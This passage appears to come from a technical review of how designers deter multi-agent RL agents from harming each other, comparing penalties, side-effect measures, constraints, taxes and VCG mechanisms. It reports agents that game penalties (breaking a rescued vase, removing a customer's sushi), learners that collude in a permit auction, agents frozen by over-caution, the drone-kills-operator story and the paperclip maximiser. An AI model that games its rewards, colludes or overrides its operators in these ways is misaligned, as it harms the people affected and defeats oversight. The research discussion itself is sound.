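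Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Peter Lee, an ethicist whom Lowry interviewed for *US Air Force denies AI drone 'killed' operator in simulation*, found the scenario credible but thought the checks before any real flight made it very unlikely. The story illustrates a badly chosen penalty but is not evidence of how often training would produce such behaviour.

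### Where a list works

Penalties for listed acts can work well when a program can recognise the acts reliably. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks that required typing commands into a real computer system. A fixed set of rules checked each command and deducted points for destructive ones, such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent also issued about 13 productive commands per attempt, compared with about 4 without the penalty, so it had not avoided violations simply by ceasing to act.

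The model completed about 10 percent of the tasks with the penalty and 12 percent without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. With so few successes, the test can't show how much the penalty would reduce a more capable agent's completion rate. Agents trained on simpler practice tasks with penalties and some additional help completed most of them with almost no violations.

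Li and Shi focus on rules that an agent can keep or break without affecting whether it completes the task. A modest penalty may be enough to make the agent follow such a rule. A shove is harder to deter because the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from it.

With a broad prohibition, the designer doesn't have to list every harmful act, but harmless acts are ruled out too. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied language-model agents that share a workspace and do each other unreviewed favours, some of which harm an absent team. A rule confining each agent's direct changes to its own task would prevent those favours, including the harmless ones.

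### Penalizing changes to the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to do without a list. They penalized the agent for moving the world away from a baseline:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures the difference between the two states and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through a vase but not the large gain from breaking eggs for an omelette that somebody ordered.

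One choice for d is unreachability, which is 0 if the agent is already in the baseline state and 1 if it can never get back there. Any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so after breaking one vase the agent can break a hundred more for free. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d = average over states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

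R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to s and 0 if it never can. It falls in between if reaching s is uncertain or, in one version, if s is far away. Suppose a room has two vases, and all that matters is whether each is whole or broken, which gives four possible states. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so d is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so d rises to 0.75 and breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty.

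### How a baseline can cost someone a meal

The choice of baseline can make such a penalty harmful. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't change how quickly it can get there.

If the baseline is the state of the restaurant at the start, the penalty treats the customer's meal as damage. Agents that used relative reachability with this baseline removed the sushi to stop the customer from eating it. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, they scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the berry game, the same baseline would give an agent a reason to stop its partner from eating berries.

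Designers can correct this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that comparison the customer eats anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline created a different problem in another test, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break.

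Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent receives the penalty for a change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed damage, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. With this baseline, relative reachability passed all three main tests: the sushi, the vase on the belt, and a box that the agent should not push into a corner. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline in a newer method for avoiding harm to the environment.

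The method would be harder to use in practice than the tests suggest. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who had such a measure could train the agent on it directly. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which is possible only in very small worlds.

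Even doing nothing can be a poor standard for measuring harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car would bring no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

A more basic problem is that relative reachability measures what the agent can reach, so it can miss harm to partners. If the berry game continues long enough for a shoved partner to return, the agent can get back to every arrangement of players and bushes by waiting, so the version that ignores delay may not penalize the shove. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of two later side-effect methods, because the futures they protect are the agent's own options.

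### Adding the next person's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the agent's own options with those of the people who come after it. Their agent finishes its task, and then others act. While it works, it receives α₁ times its ordinary reward. At the end it also receives an extra amount:

extra reward = γ × α₂ × sum over V of P(V) × V(final state)

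Each V is an estimate of how well someone could do from the state the agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability that this estimate is the right one. The caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects, respectively.

The method was tested in a simulated kitchen, where a cook lost 1 point for every step. The table compares an agent that ignores others, one that accounts for its own next visit, and one that accounts for the next cook. Each pair of numbers gives the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's.

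| Kitchen task | Ignores others | Considers its own next visit | Considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge after making a salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Clean up peanuts before an allergic cook arrives | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Put the salt where a shorter cook can reach it | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Turn on the oven for the next cook's cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

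"Impossible" means that the next cook could not finish. The peanut task shows why it matters whose prospects the reward counts. An agent without an allergy only wiped the kitchen for its own benefit, but an allergic cook needed it disinfected. In the cookie task, the agent goes beyond preventing harm by taking one extra step to save the next cook two.

The researchers also describe one version that counts only the worst-off person and another that gives no credit for making anyone better off than at the start. The second is closer to a pure penalty for harm, though an earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent might still do some damage and then just enough good to cancel it.

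Too large a caring coefficient can make the outcome worse. In a crafting game with one key to the factory, an agent with a small coefficient returned the key on its way out, losing almost no reward. With a much larger coefficient, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the next player, and the two players' average reward fell. In another example, a garden's owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gives the owner's losses a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it counts one trespass as a loss of 200 points, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer path too.

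In the berry game, the 2022 formula could miss the harm from a shove. If the partner returns before the agent finishes, the partner's prospects at the end are unchanged, so the agent's reward doesn't reflect the 100 berries the partner lost. The 2021 version has a formula for players who act at the same time, which adds a fraction of the other player's reward to the agent's at every step. If that fraction is α, a shove changes the agent's reward by 60 − 100α, so any α above 0.6 removes the incentive to shove.

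The researchers tried this formula in the crafting game, with a second player that followed a fixed program:

| Weight on the other player | Agent's reward | Other player's reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| From 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other player go first |

The agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other player 90, so a penalty weight just above 1/90 is enough to make returning it worthwhile. The berry game needs a weight more than 50 times as large, because the agent gives up much more. Designers therefore can't use the weight that worked in one game to estimate the weight another game needs.

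These are grid games, and in most of them the agent knew exactly what the next player wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong estimates of this could make the agent harmful. They also warn that players may score on different scales, which makes the weights hard to choose. An agent that expects a bad final result may also avoid finishing, although they prove that it will finish if every step carries a penalty and rewards are not discounted.

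### Setting a limit and letting training find the price

A designer can instead decide how much harm to allow and leave the size of the penalty to the training algorithm. A constrained Markov game adds two things to a Markov game: a cost, which measures harm at each step, and a limit d on the expected total cost. In the version that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) use in *SafeDiSTL*, a team of agents maximises its expected reward J_R subject to

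J_C ≤ d

where J_C is the expected cost. A common training method turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. The agents maximise J_R − λ × (J_C − d), and after each update of the policy the algorithm changes the multiplier λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

The penalty per unit of harm rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it. The number η sets how fast this penalty changes.

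Suppose the berry designer allows one shove per ten games, so d is 0.1, and sets η to 10. The agent starts by shoving in every game, so λ rises by 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 per update. After seven updates λ is 63, more than the 60 berries a shove brings, and the agent stops. If an exclusion lasts 40 rounds during training, a shove brings 120 berries and λ keeps rising until it passes that amount after 14 updates, so the designer doesn't have to know what a shove is worth.

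The penalty λ then falls by 1 per update because the agent is now below the limit. When λ drops under 60, the agent shoves again and λ jumps by 9. In this simple model, the agent ends up shoving in one update out of ten, which satisfies the limit on average. But if training stops on an update in which the agent shoves, the finished agent shoves every time.

Real policies change more gradually, but oscillation is a known weakness of these methods. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses using a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state, which could control local risks better than a single multiplier. It finds that learning such a network amplifies the oscillations.

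Harm that is low on average can still be severe for one partner. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses violations averaged over training episodes, and assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Nine peaceful games with somebody else lower the average, but they don't help a partner who lost all its berries in a tenth game.

### Limits on a team

When several agents are learning, an algorithm also has to determine which of them should change their behaviour. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) identifies two main difficulties. The number of joint situations and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and each agent may have its own safety limit to meet while cooperating. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent keeps its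 own multiplier and raises it when its results fall short of the required level.

Zheng and colleagues consider three robots pushing a package past an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty when the package hits the obstacle, they may make conflicting corrections and get stuck. SafeDiSTL estimates how strongly each robot's action affected the collision and sets its penalty in proportion. If the shared penalty would have been 6 each and the influences are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, the robots receive penalties of 12, 3 and 3, which still average 6. The method measures only the strength of each robot's influence, so a robot that pushed hard to avoid the collision could receive a large penalty.

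The table gives the results with one obstacle as shares of test runs. MAPPO is a standard method that ignores the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, and MACPO is designed to keep each policy update within the limit.

| Method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
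| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

Adding an ordinary multiplier made the robots touch the obstacle less often, but they also reached the goal much less often, so safe deliveries did not increase. SafeDiSTL did far better, but it completed only slightly more than a third of its runs safely. With three obstacles, its safe completion rate fell to 3.5 percent, which was still the highest of the four methods.

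In a traffic simulation, all three constrained methods nearly eliminated overcrowding in the city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71 percent as many trips as MAPPO, MACPO 48 percent and MAPPO-Lagrangian 43 percent. Dividing the cost more accurately therefore reduces the performance lost to safety, at least in simulations where the algorithm can calculate the effect of each action.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in tests where several agents control parts of one simulated body and must stay below a speed limit. After a million steps, MACPO met the tight limits in all three tests and MAPPO-Lagrangian in two, but only at very low reward. With ten times as much training, MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three at higher reward, while MACPO met only one.

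These experiments provide little evidence about selfish agents. The robots share a reward, and the limits concern collisions, congestion and speed. Unlike the berry game, these tests never let one agent gain from another's loss.

### Deciding what to limit

The multiplier solves the problem of how large to make the penalty, but it doesn't help with kinds of harm the designer didn't list. If the designer counts only shoves as harm, an agent that blocks its partner without shoving has a harm count of zero, however high λ rises. It collects 160 berries and stays within the limit.

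The designer could measure harm by the berries the partner loses, which would cover shoving, blocking and pushing ahead. But the loss depends on what it is measured against. Suppose the limit is 10 lost berries over 20 rounds. If the loss is measured against what the partner would collect alongside a peaceful agent, the partner must finish with at least 90 berries, so the agent can take up to 110, slightly more than an equal share. If it is measured against what the partner would collect with no agent present, the partner must finish with at least 150, so the agent can take at most 50, a quarter of the crop.

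*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires this choice. It subtracts a weighted "harm rate" from the outcome, and calculates that rate by comparing the action with a reference action. The two treatments in the previous section save equally many patients, but only one kills people who would have recovered. If the reference is no treatment, any positive weight favours the harmless treatment. A different reference action could change the harm rates.

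Designers must also decide whether the limit on harm or the task comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes an earlier method that prioritizes the task and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. In the unpenalized berry game, an agent allowed to lose 20 berries could not give up shoving, because it would collect 60 fewer berries without it.

### Agents that learn to do nothing

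An agent can avoid most penalties by standing still. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that received heavy penalties early in training and became too cautious to learn the task. As the researchers tightened the cost limit, the agents failed less often but also did less. At a limit of 0.01, the agent learned not to move. Resetting another cautious agent so that it would explore again caused significantly more failures during training.

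A large penalty in the berry game could have the same effect. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and a beginner that goes to the bushes sometimes shoves its partner by accident. The agent earns 100 berries in a peaceful game, 160 − 1,000 = −840 in a game with a shove, and 0 if it stays away from the bushes. Going to the bushes is worthwhile on average only if it shoves in fewer than about 11 percent of games. A beginner that shoves more often may learn to stay away, and then it never discovers that it could pick berries without shoving. With a penalty of 61, the agent earns 99 even in a game with a shove, so it keeps picking and has time to learn not to shove.

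When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run. They call this the "inaction trap", and their training method helps to explain it. The model makes several attempts at a task and learns from the differences between their scores. If every attempt fails, they all get the same task reward, so only the penalty separates them and the attempt that does the least scores highest.

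One remedy keeps the task reward, adds a small reward for following the rule, and shows the agent some examples of acceptable behaviour at the start. It penalizes specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent could avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by doing nothing.

That last rule can leave a partner unprotected. In the version of the berry game where watering the bushes takes two people, an agent that stands idle commits no listed offence, but its partner finishes with 80 berries instead of 100.

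*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns that a side-effect penalty may lower performance on the main task, which could tempt developers to compromise on safety to stay competitive. A designer whose berry-picking agent refuses to approach the bushes might reduce the penalty from 1,000 to 50. The agent would start picking again, but it would also have a reason to shove, because shoving would still leave it with 160 − 50 = 110.

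## Can an agent be charged what its actions cost the other players?

A designer can charge an agent for the damage it does if somebody can measure the damage and enforce the charge. Both are easy in a simulation, where the program that runs the game already records every player's score. Because the charge rises with the damage, it deters a shove that excludes the partner for 40 rounds as well as one that excludes the partner for 20, which a fixed penalty of 61 berries does not. But an agent that gains more from the harm than its partner loses will accept the charge and do the harm anyway.

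### Adding the partner's berries

The simplest way to make an agent bear its partner's losses is to add a fraction w of the partner's berries to the agent's reward. In the berry game, this stops the shove once w exceeds 0.6. That threshold rises with the number of berries the agent can pick alone, from 0.2 at a limit of 6 a round to 1 at a limit of 10.

At a limit of 10, even full sharing (w = 1) leaves the agent indifferent to shoving, because the pair's total is 200 with or without a shove, regardless of who gets the berries. Raising w above 1 breaks the tie but makes the agent value its partner's berries more than its own. With w = 1.1, an equal split is worth 210 to the agent, but it can get 220 by leaving every berry to its partner.

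Sharing also rewards an agent for work that others did, a problem that Hughes and colleagues say gets worse as the group grows. They add that in realistic settings the designer may not be able to see everyone's reward, for example because of privacy.

### Penalizing inequality

Hughes and colleagues wanted a reward that does depend on who gets what. They took a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for human behaviour and built it into the rewards of reinforcement learners:

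U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, N is the number of players, and the sums run over the other players. The weight α sets how much the agent loses when it earns less than others, and β sets how much it loses when it earns more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

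In the berry game, a shove puts the agent 160 berries ahead of its partner, so shoving is worth 160 − 160β, and leaving the partner alone is better once β exceeds 0.375. With a picking limit of 10, the threshold rises to 0.5. An agent with a β above that leaves its partner alone, even though it would be indifferent if the players fully shared their rewards. A β of 0.05 looks much too small, since it lowers the value of a shove by only 8 berries.

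The learners use a modified version, though, because players in a long game earn their rewards at different moments. The agent compares running totals:

running total = γλ × previous running total + new reward

where γ is the discount factor and λ is another number the researchers choose. The agent loses reward at every step for the current gap, so it pays for the same lead many times over. If the totals keep 95 percent of their value each round, a β of 0.05 costs the shover about 62 berries over 20 rounds. It finishes with just under 98, and peace wins narrowly. If they keep 90 percent, the cost is about 48 and the shove wins.

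Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents. In Cleanup, when all five had the guilt term, two regularly cleaned the river and the group collected far more apples than ordinary learners did. The envy term didn't help there. In Harvest, the guilt term helped only a little, but one agent with the envy term and the fining beam was enough to keep the apples growing.

The formula helps partly because it signals harm early. A player that strips a patch in Harvest gets the apples immediately, but the loss comes so much later that a learner struggles to connect the two. The inequality appears as soon as the player pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the extra signal, its benefit disappeared.

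Giving an agent envy is risky if it can hurt other players. In one small test game, a player with fewer apples could press a button that removed apples from the richer player's room. Pressing it gained the player nothing, and ordinary learners left it alone, but envious ones pressed it. Suppose a berry agent picks 4 berries a round while its partner picks 6. If only berries count, a shove raises the agent's result from 80 to 160, a gain of 80. Under the one-shot formula with α = 5 and β = 0.05, a shove raises it from −120 to 152, a gain of 272, so the formula more than triples the incentive to shove.

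The guilt term has the opposite weakness. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable, and cooperation in Cleanup required most of the population to be guilty agents.

### Charging for the damage

A Pigouvian tax charges the agent for what its partner loses. A shove leaves the partner with 100 fewer berries than peaceful picking would, so the agent keeps 160 − 100 = 60, less than the 100 it gets in peace. If the shove lasts 40 rounds, the agent picks 320 berries, is charged 200 and keeps 120, compared with 200 in peace. The charge depends only on the loss, so blocking the partner's path brings the same charge as a shove that causes the same loss.

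Pushing ahead is harder to deter. An agent that takes 8 berries a round and leaves 2 for its partner picks 160 in total. The tax deducts the 60 its partner lost, which leaves the agent with 100, the same as under peace. Because no berries rot, the agent gains exactly what its partner loses, so the tax cancels the gain but adds no further penalty. To rule out pushing ahead, the designer would have to charge the agent more than its partner lost.

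A designer can work out the tax for the berry game by hand, but *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains a program to learn it. The paper defines an agent's externality as the gap between the best total reward the group could reach and the total it reaches when that agent alone departs from its best action. Since nobody knows the best total in advance, a central planner is trained alongside the players. At each step, the planner observes the whole state and everyone's actions, takes a share of each agent's reward as tax, and pays out shares of the pool as allowances. Its reward is the sum of the players' rewards, and training also pushes it to keep taxes and allowances in balance.

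Hua and colleagues prove that a planner that maximises the total arrives at charges qualitatively equivalent to the ideal tax, but the proof ignores how the agents influence one another. A tax on rewards also can't be applied to the shove, because the shove earns no berries when it happens. In the berry game, the planner would instead have to take more than 37.5 percent of what the agent picks while its partner is away.

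Their first test, Escape Room, has a door that opens only if enough players pull a lever. The player at the door gets 10 points and each lever-puller loses 1, so everyone would rather wait at the door. The best total is 9 points with two players, when one pulls, and 8 with three, when two pull. Ordinary learners failed completely. Players under the planner reached the best total in a single step, because the planner taxed whoever went through the door and rewarded whoever pulled. By Hua and colleagues' definition, a player who opens the door when that is the best thing to do causes no externality. The tax on that player is therefore less a charge for damage than a way to raise the reward for pulling the lever.

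In a five-player version of Cleanup, the planner's charges produced a division of labour. One agent cleaned full time and got its reward from allowances, two only picked apples and paid heavy taxes, and two did some of each. Inequity aversion did badly even with two players once the map grew from 7 by 7 squares to 10 by 10. These results support taxing free-riding, but they are weaker evidence about taxing attacks, because the players in this version could move, clean and pick apples but had no beam to use on each other.

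### When the rewards change

A charge has to rise with the rewards it is meant to offset. If the designer raises the value of a berry from 1 point to 10, a shove brings 600 extra points, and a charge still set at 100 no longer deters it.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoid fixed amounts with a method called DRIVE, which also needs no central planner. With two players it works as follows:

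1. An agent whose latest result is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to the other player.
2. The other player subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the other player subtracts it.

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its victim gets −3. In the worst case for the defector, the exchange swaps the last two payoffs, giving the defector −3 and the victim 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the other player does, even if every payoff is multiplied by 10. Inequity aversion with Hughes and colleagues' weights does much worse here. It lowers the lone defector's payoff only from 0 to −0.15, which is still better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. It also lowers the victim's payoff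 from −3 to −18, which makes cooperating even riskier.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on four games, first with steady rewards and then with rewards that grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated during training. With steady rewards, a method called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, did about as well as DRIVE, and slightly better in a 12-player version of Harvest. With changing rewards, cooperation under MATE fell in almost every test, sometimes below that of agents with no incentives. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards neared zero.

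The method relies on honest messages, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a player who sends a false difference could impose a penalty on an innocent player. The victim must also be able to send messages. In the berry game, the only other player is the one the agent has just shoved out, and if that player can't send messages while it is away, the agent keeps all 160 berries. A difference in rewards also isn't always a sign of harm, so a player who picks faster would lose its lead in the same way as one who shoves.

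### Paying for what others would have had

Ng and colleagues use a payment from auction theory, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves and usually shortened to VCG. Every player reports how much each possible course of action is worth to it. A central program, the mechanism, chooses the course with the highest total, and each player then pays

payment_i = max over b of Σ v_j(b) − Σ v_j(a*)

Both sums run over the players other than *i*. v_j is player *j*'s reported value, a* is the chosen course, and b ranges over all the courses the mechanism could have chosen. The payment is what the others would have had if *i*'s wishes hadn't counted, minus what they get from a*.

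Without the agent, the partner in the berry game would finish with 160 berries. If the agent is peaceful, the partner finishes with 100, so the agent is charged 60 and keeps 40. If the agent shoves the partner, the partner finishes with nothing, so the agent is charged 160 and keeps 0. The agent therefore does better by being peaceful.

An agent can't improve on this by lying. It keeps its own value minus the payment, which equals its true value plus the others' reported values, minus a number that depends only on the others' reports. The agent can't change that number, so it wants the course with the highest sum of the first two. The mechanism chooses that course if the agent reports truthfully, even if the others lie. If the others are truthful too, that course has the highest true total. Suppose the agent claims that shoving is worth 300 to it. The mechanism compares 300 with 200 and picks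 the shove. The agent gets 160 berries but pays 160, when it could have kept 40 by telling the truth.

The table compares the remedies. A value of 0.6 for β is an illustration, used here in the one-shot formula.

| Remedy | Limit of 8: peace | Limit of 8: shove | Limit of 10: peace | Limit of 10: shove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 160 | 100 | 200 |
| Full sharing (w = 1) | 200 | 160 | 200 | 200 |
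| Inequity aversion (β = 0.6) | 100 | 64 | 100 | 80 |
| Pigouvian tax | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| VCG payment | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full sharing, the tax and the VCG payment all tie in the last two columns because all three reward the agent for the pair's total. The tax subtracts a constant 100 from that total, and the VCG payment subtracts 160 or 200. A constant doesn't change what the agent prefers, but it matters a good deal if the berries are real. Under VCG, each player pays 60 in peace, so the mechanism collects 120 of the 200 berries and each keeps 40, half of what they would average by fighting over the shove.

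Ng and colleagues prove that players with non-negative values never end up below zero by taking part, but this doesn't guarantee that they end up better off than in the original game. If the payment is only a number in a training signal, no player loses any berries. For cases where the payment is real, they describe a variant in which the agents pay each other and the payments add up to zero. In that variant, an agent that reports truthfully is guaranteed a fixed expected result, whatever the others report.

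### Agents that have to learn what to report

In a game with many steps, the agents submit new reports at every step, and the mechanism chooses everyone's actions. This gives the mechanism much more control than a charge alone would, because an agent can't choose to shove another player and pay for it afterward.

Agents' reports also have to account for future steps. Ng and colleagues imagine a factory with material for two units of a product that spoils after one step. Three customers value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and the third is still one step away. If each reports what a unit would be worth to it without considering the others, the mechanism may assign the first unit to the customer who hasn't arrived. That unit goes to waste, and the customers get 100 in value instead of 180. To avoid this, each agent reports its expected future reward under the mechanism's later choices, minus the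 payments it expects to make. The first two customers then get a unit each.

With reports of this kind, honesty is an agent's best policy if all the others are honest, which is a weaker guarantee than in the one-step case. It also depends on the agents knowing exactly how their world works. Real agents would have to learn this, so Ng and colleagues have each one predict both what will happen next and what it will have to pay. If every agent gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, a classic result in game theory suggests that they will approach an equilibrium, where none can gain much by changing its strategy alone. But Ng and colleagues cite a finding that honesty is harder to secure when agents are still learning what things are worth to them.

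The mechanism could do the learning instead. It would first need a period of exploration to estimate how the other players would fare without each agent in turn. That is practical in a simulator, where early mistakes harm nobody.

### Refineries that learn to bid

A tax requires an authority that knows the price of the harm, whereas cap-and-trade fixes the amount of harm and lets trading set the price. Ng and colleagues illustrate both with two simulated oil refineries that earn 20 cents a litre, one of which emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other for the same output.

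When pollution is free, both refineries run at full capacity and emit about 303,000 tons a day. Charging them 190 dollars a ton, the assumed damage, cuts this to about 28,000. Under the cap, the refineries bid for 15,000 one-ton permits, sold in five lots of 3,000. The highest bidder wins each lot and pays the second-highest bid. This is a VCG payment, because that bid is what the other refinery would have gained from the permits.

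Ng and colleagues first had each refinery bid the full extra profit a lot would bring, then replaced these honest bidders with reinforcement learners.

| What each refinery does | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Bids the full value of each lot | About $750 |
| Learns to maximise its own profit | About $100 |
| Learns to maximise the two refineries' joint profit | $0 |
| Learns to maximise its own profit minus its rival's | Around $550, rising and falling |

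The learners that drove the price to zero exchanged no messages, and each saw only how many permits both held. Even the learners with purely selfish rewards pushed the price down to about half the assumed damage. Emissions still stayed within the cap because nobody could emit without a permit, so the public was no worse off than with honest bidders. An authority that relied on the price alone would not have had this protection.

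The public doesn't bid in this auction either. A refinery pays for its rival's lost profit, but the harm to everyone else is accounted for only through the number of permits, which someone outside the market has to choose.

### Paperclips

Ng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They argue that a mechanism would stop the system. Each further batch of paperclips brings it less reward, while the other agents value stopping it more as the damage grows. At some point, the other agents' combined value for stopping exceeds the system's value for continuing, and the mechanism halts production.

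The argument depends on rewards that really do diminish, so the system must not be able to tamper with its own reward. It also requires the system and the people it affects to have roughly comparable stakes. Suppose a hundred people would each lose 1 point from the next batch. If the batch is worth 30 points to the system, production stops. If it is worth 1,000, the system accepts the 100-point deduction and continues, without deceiving anyone. Ng and colleagues accept that social controls can't restrain a single superintelligent agent whose welfare dominates everyone else's.

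### What a price leaves out

All these methods depend on knowing what the victims have lost. In a simulation, the designer can read the loss from the score, but the score may omit most of what matters. If a tax of 100 covers only the berries a person loses, and being shoved hurts them as much as losing 50 more, the tax is a third too low. Under VCG, players report their own losses, which helps only those who can report. A small child or an animal can't, nor can a person who isn't connected to the system.

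The mechanism doesn't charge or compensate anyone outside it. Suppose the berry pickers trample a neighbour's vegetables every time they pick in peace. The neighbour submits no report, so the mechanism goes on choosing peace and charging 60 for it. Likewise, an agent outside the mechanism can shove others without being charged. Ng and colleagues regard this as a key limitation, because a powerful agent can refuse to take part unless it is on a platform built for the purpose, and their approach wouldn't work on agents "in the wild". They still think the ideal version is worth studying as a benchmark for weaker schemes, including ones that recommend actions without enforcing them.

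Even inside the mechanism, no player receives the standard VCG payment. The agent that shoves gives up 160 berries, and its partner gets none of them. A designer could instead give the proceeds of a Pigouvian tax to the victim. A partner that came back after 20 rounds and received 100 berries would have lost nothing that the game counts. If the shove killed the partner, there would be nobody to compensate. The charge might still deter the killing, but its size would depend on how many rounds were left. With two rounds to go, the partner stands to lose only 10 berries, so any agent with more than that to gain would kill it.

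A language model can also read a charge for harm as permission, because it sees the rule itself, and "shoving costs 100 berries" sounds like an offer. A reinforcement learner doesn't distinguish a tax from a ban with a fine, since both are numbers in its reward. Some of Mohammadi and Yavari's agents treated advance notice of guilt as permission, planning to tap the grid and make amends later. A designer who wants a language model to treat harm as forbidden would do better to say so in the prompt and keep the charge as a backup.

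The most serious objection is that an agent will still do harm if it gains more than it is charged. Suppose the agent owns a press that makes each of its berries worth 2 points. It gets 200 points if it leaves its partner alone and 320 if it shoves its partner, so a tax of 100 still leaves it 20 points better off for shoving. Shoving is also the better choice under VCG, because it raises the players' combined total from 300 points to 320. This happens even when the harm is measured correctly and the charge is enforced, because the mechanism is designed to maximise the total, and the agent's gain of 120 points exceeds the partner's loss of 100. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a constraint on what may happen to the partner rather than a better tax.

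Ng and colleagues address some of these problems by recommending social charges alongside controls on each agent's own goals, since they say no single control is enough. For agents that keep getting richer, they also suggest measures such as partial lotteries, which would decide some outcomes by chance instead of by the highest value.

### When some agents are more patient than others

Ng and colleagues also cite an impossibility result about choosing environmental policy for groups that care differently about the future. Milgrom (2024) proves the result in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*, after the economist Kenneth Arrow described it to him.

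In the theorem, a policy chooses a collective action in each state. A policy is efficient if no other policy would make one agent better off without making another worse off. If every agent has a different discount factor and any state can follow any other, then every efficient policy is some single agent's favourite, whatever the state.

The proof relies on differences in the agents' patience. An efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with weights fixed at the start. Suppose two agents begin with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9. After 50 steps, the impatient agent's weight is less than 1 percent of the patient one's. But the policy can't depend on the date, so it must make the same choices today as it would then. Repeating the argument over longer and longer periods shows that only the most patient of the agents with any initial weight can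 keep it.

Ng and colleagues take this to mean that the most patient agent becomes a dictator. The theorem is slightly weaker, because a policy that gave that agent no weight could be another agent's favourite and still be efficient. Milgrom prefers to read the theorem as showing that no such policy can efficiently compromise between agents with different time preferences. A mechanism designed to weigh everyone's losses could therefore end up weighing only one agent's.

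The result doesn't cover the 20-round berry game, where a policy can depend on the round. It also allows compromise among agents that share a discount factor. A designer can give all the agents the same discount factor if they are trained together, but not if they come from different companies or some of the players are people.
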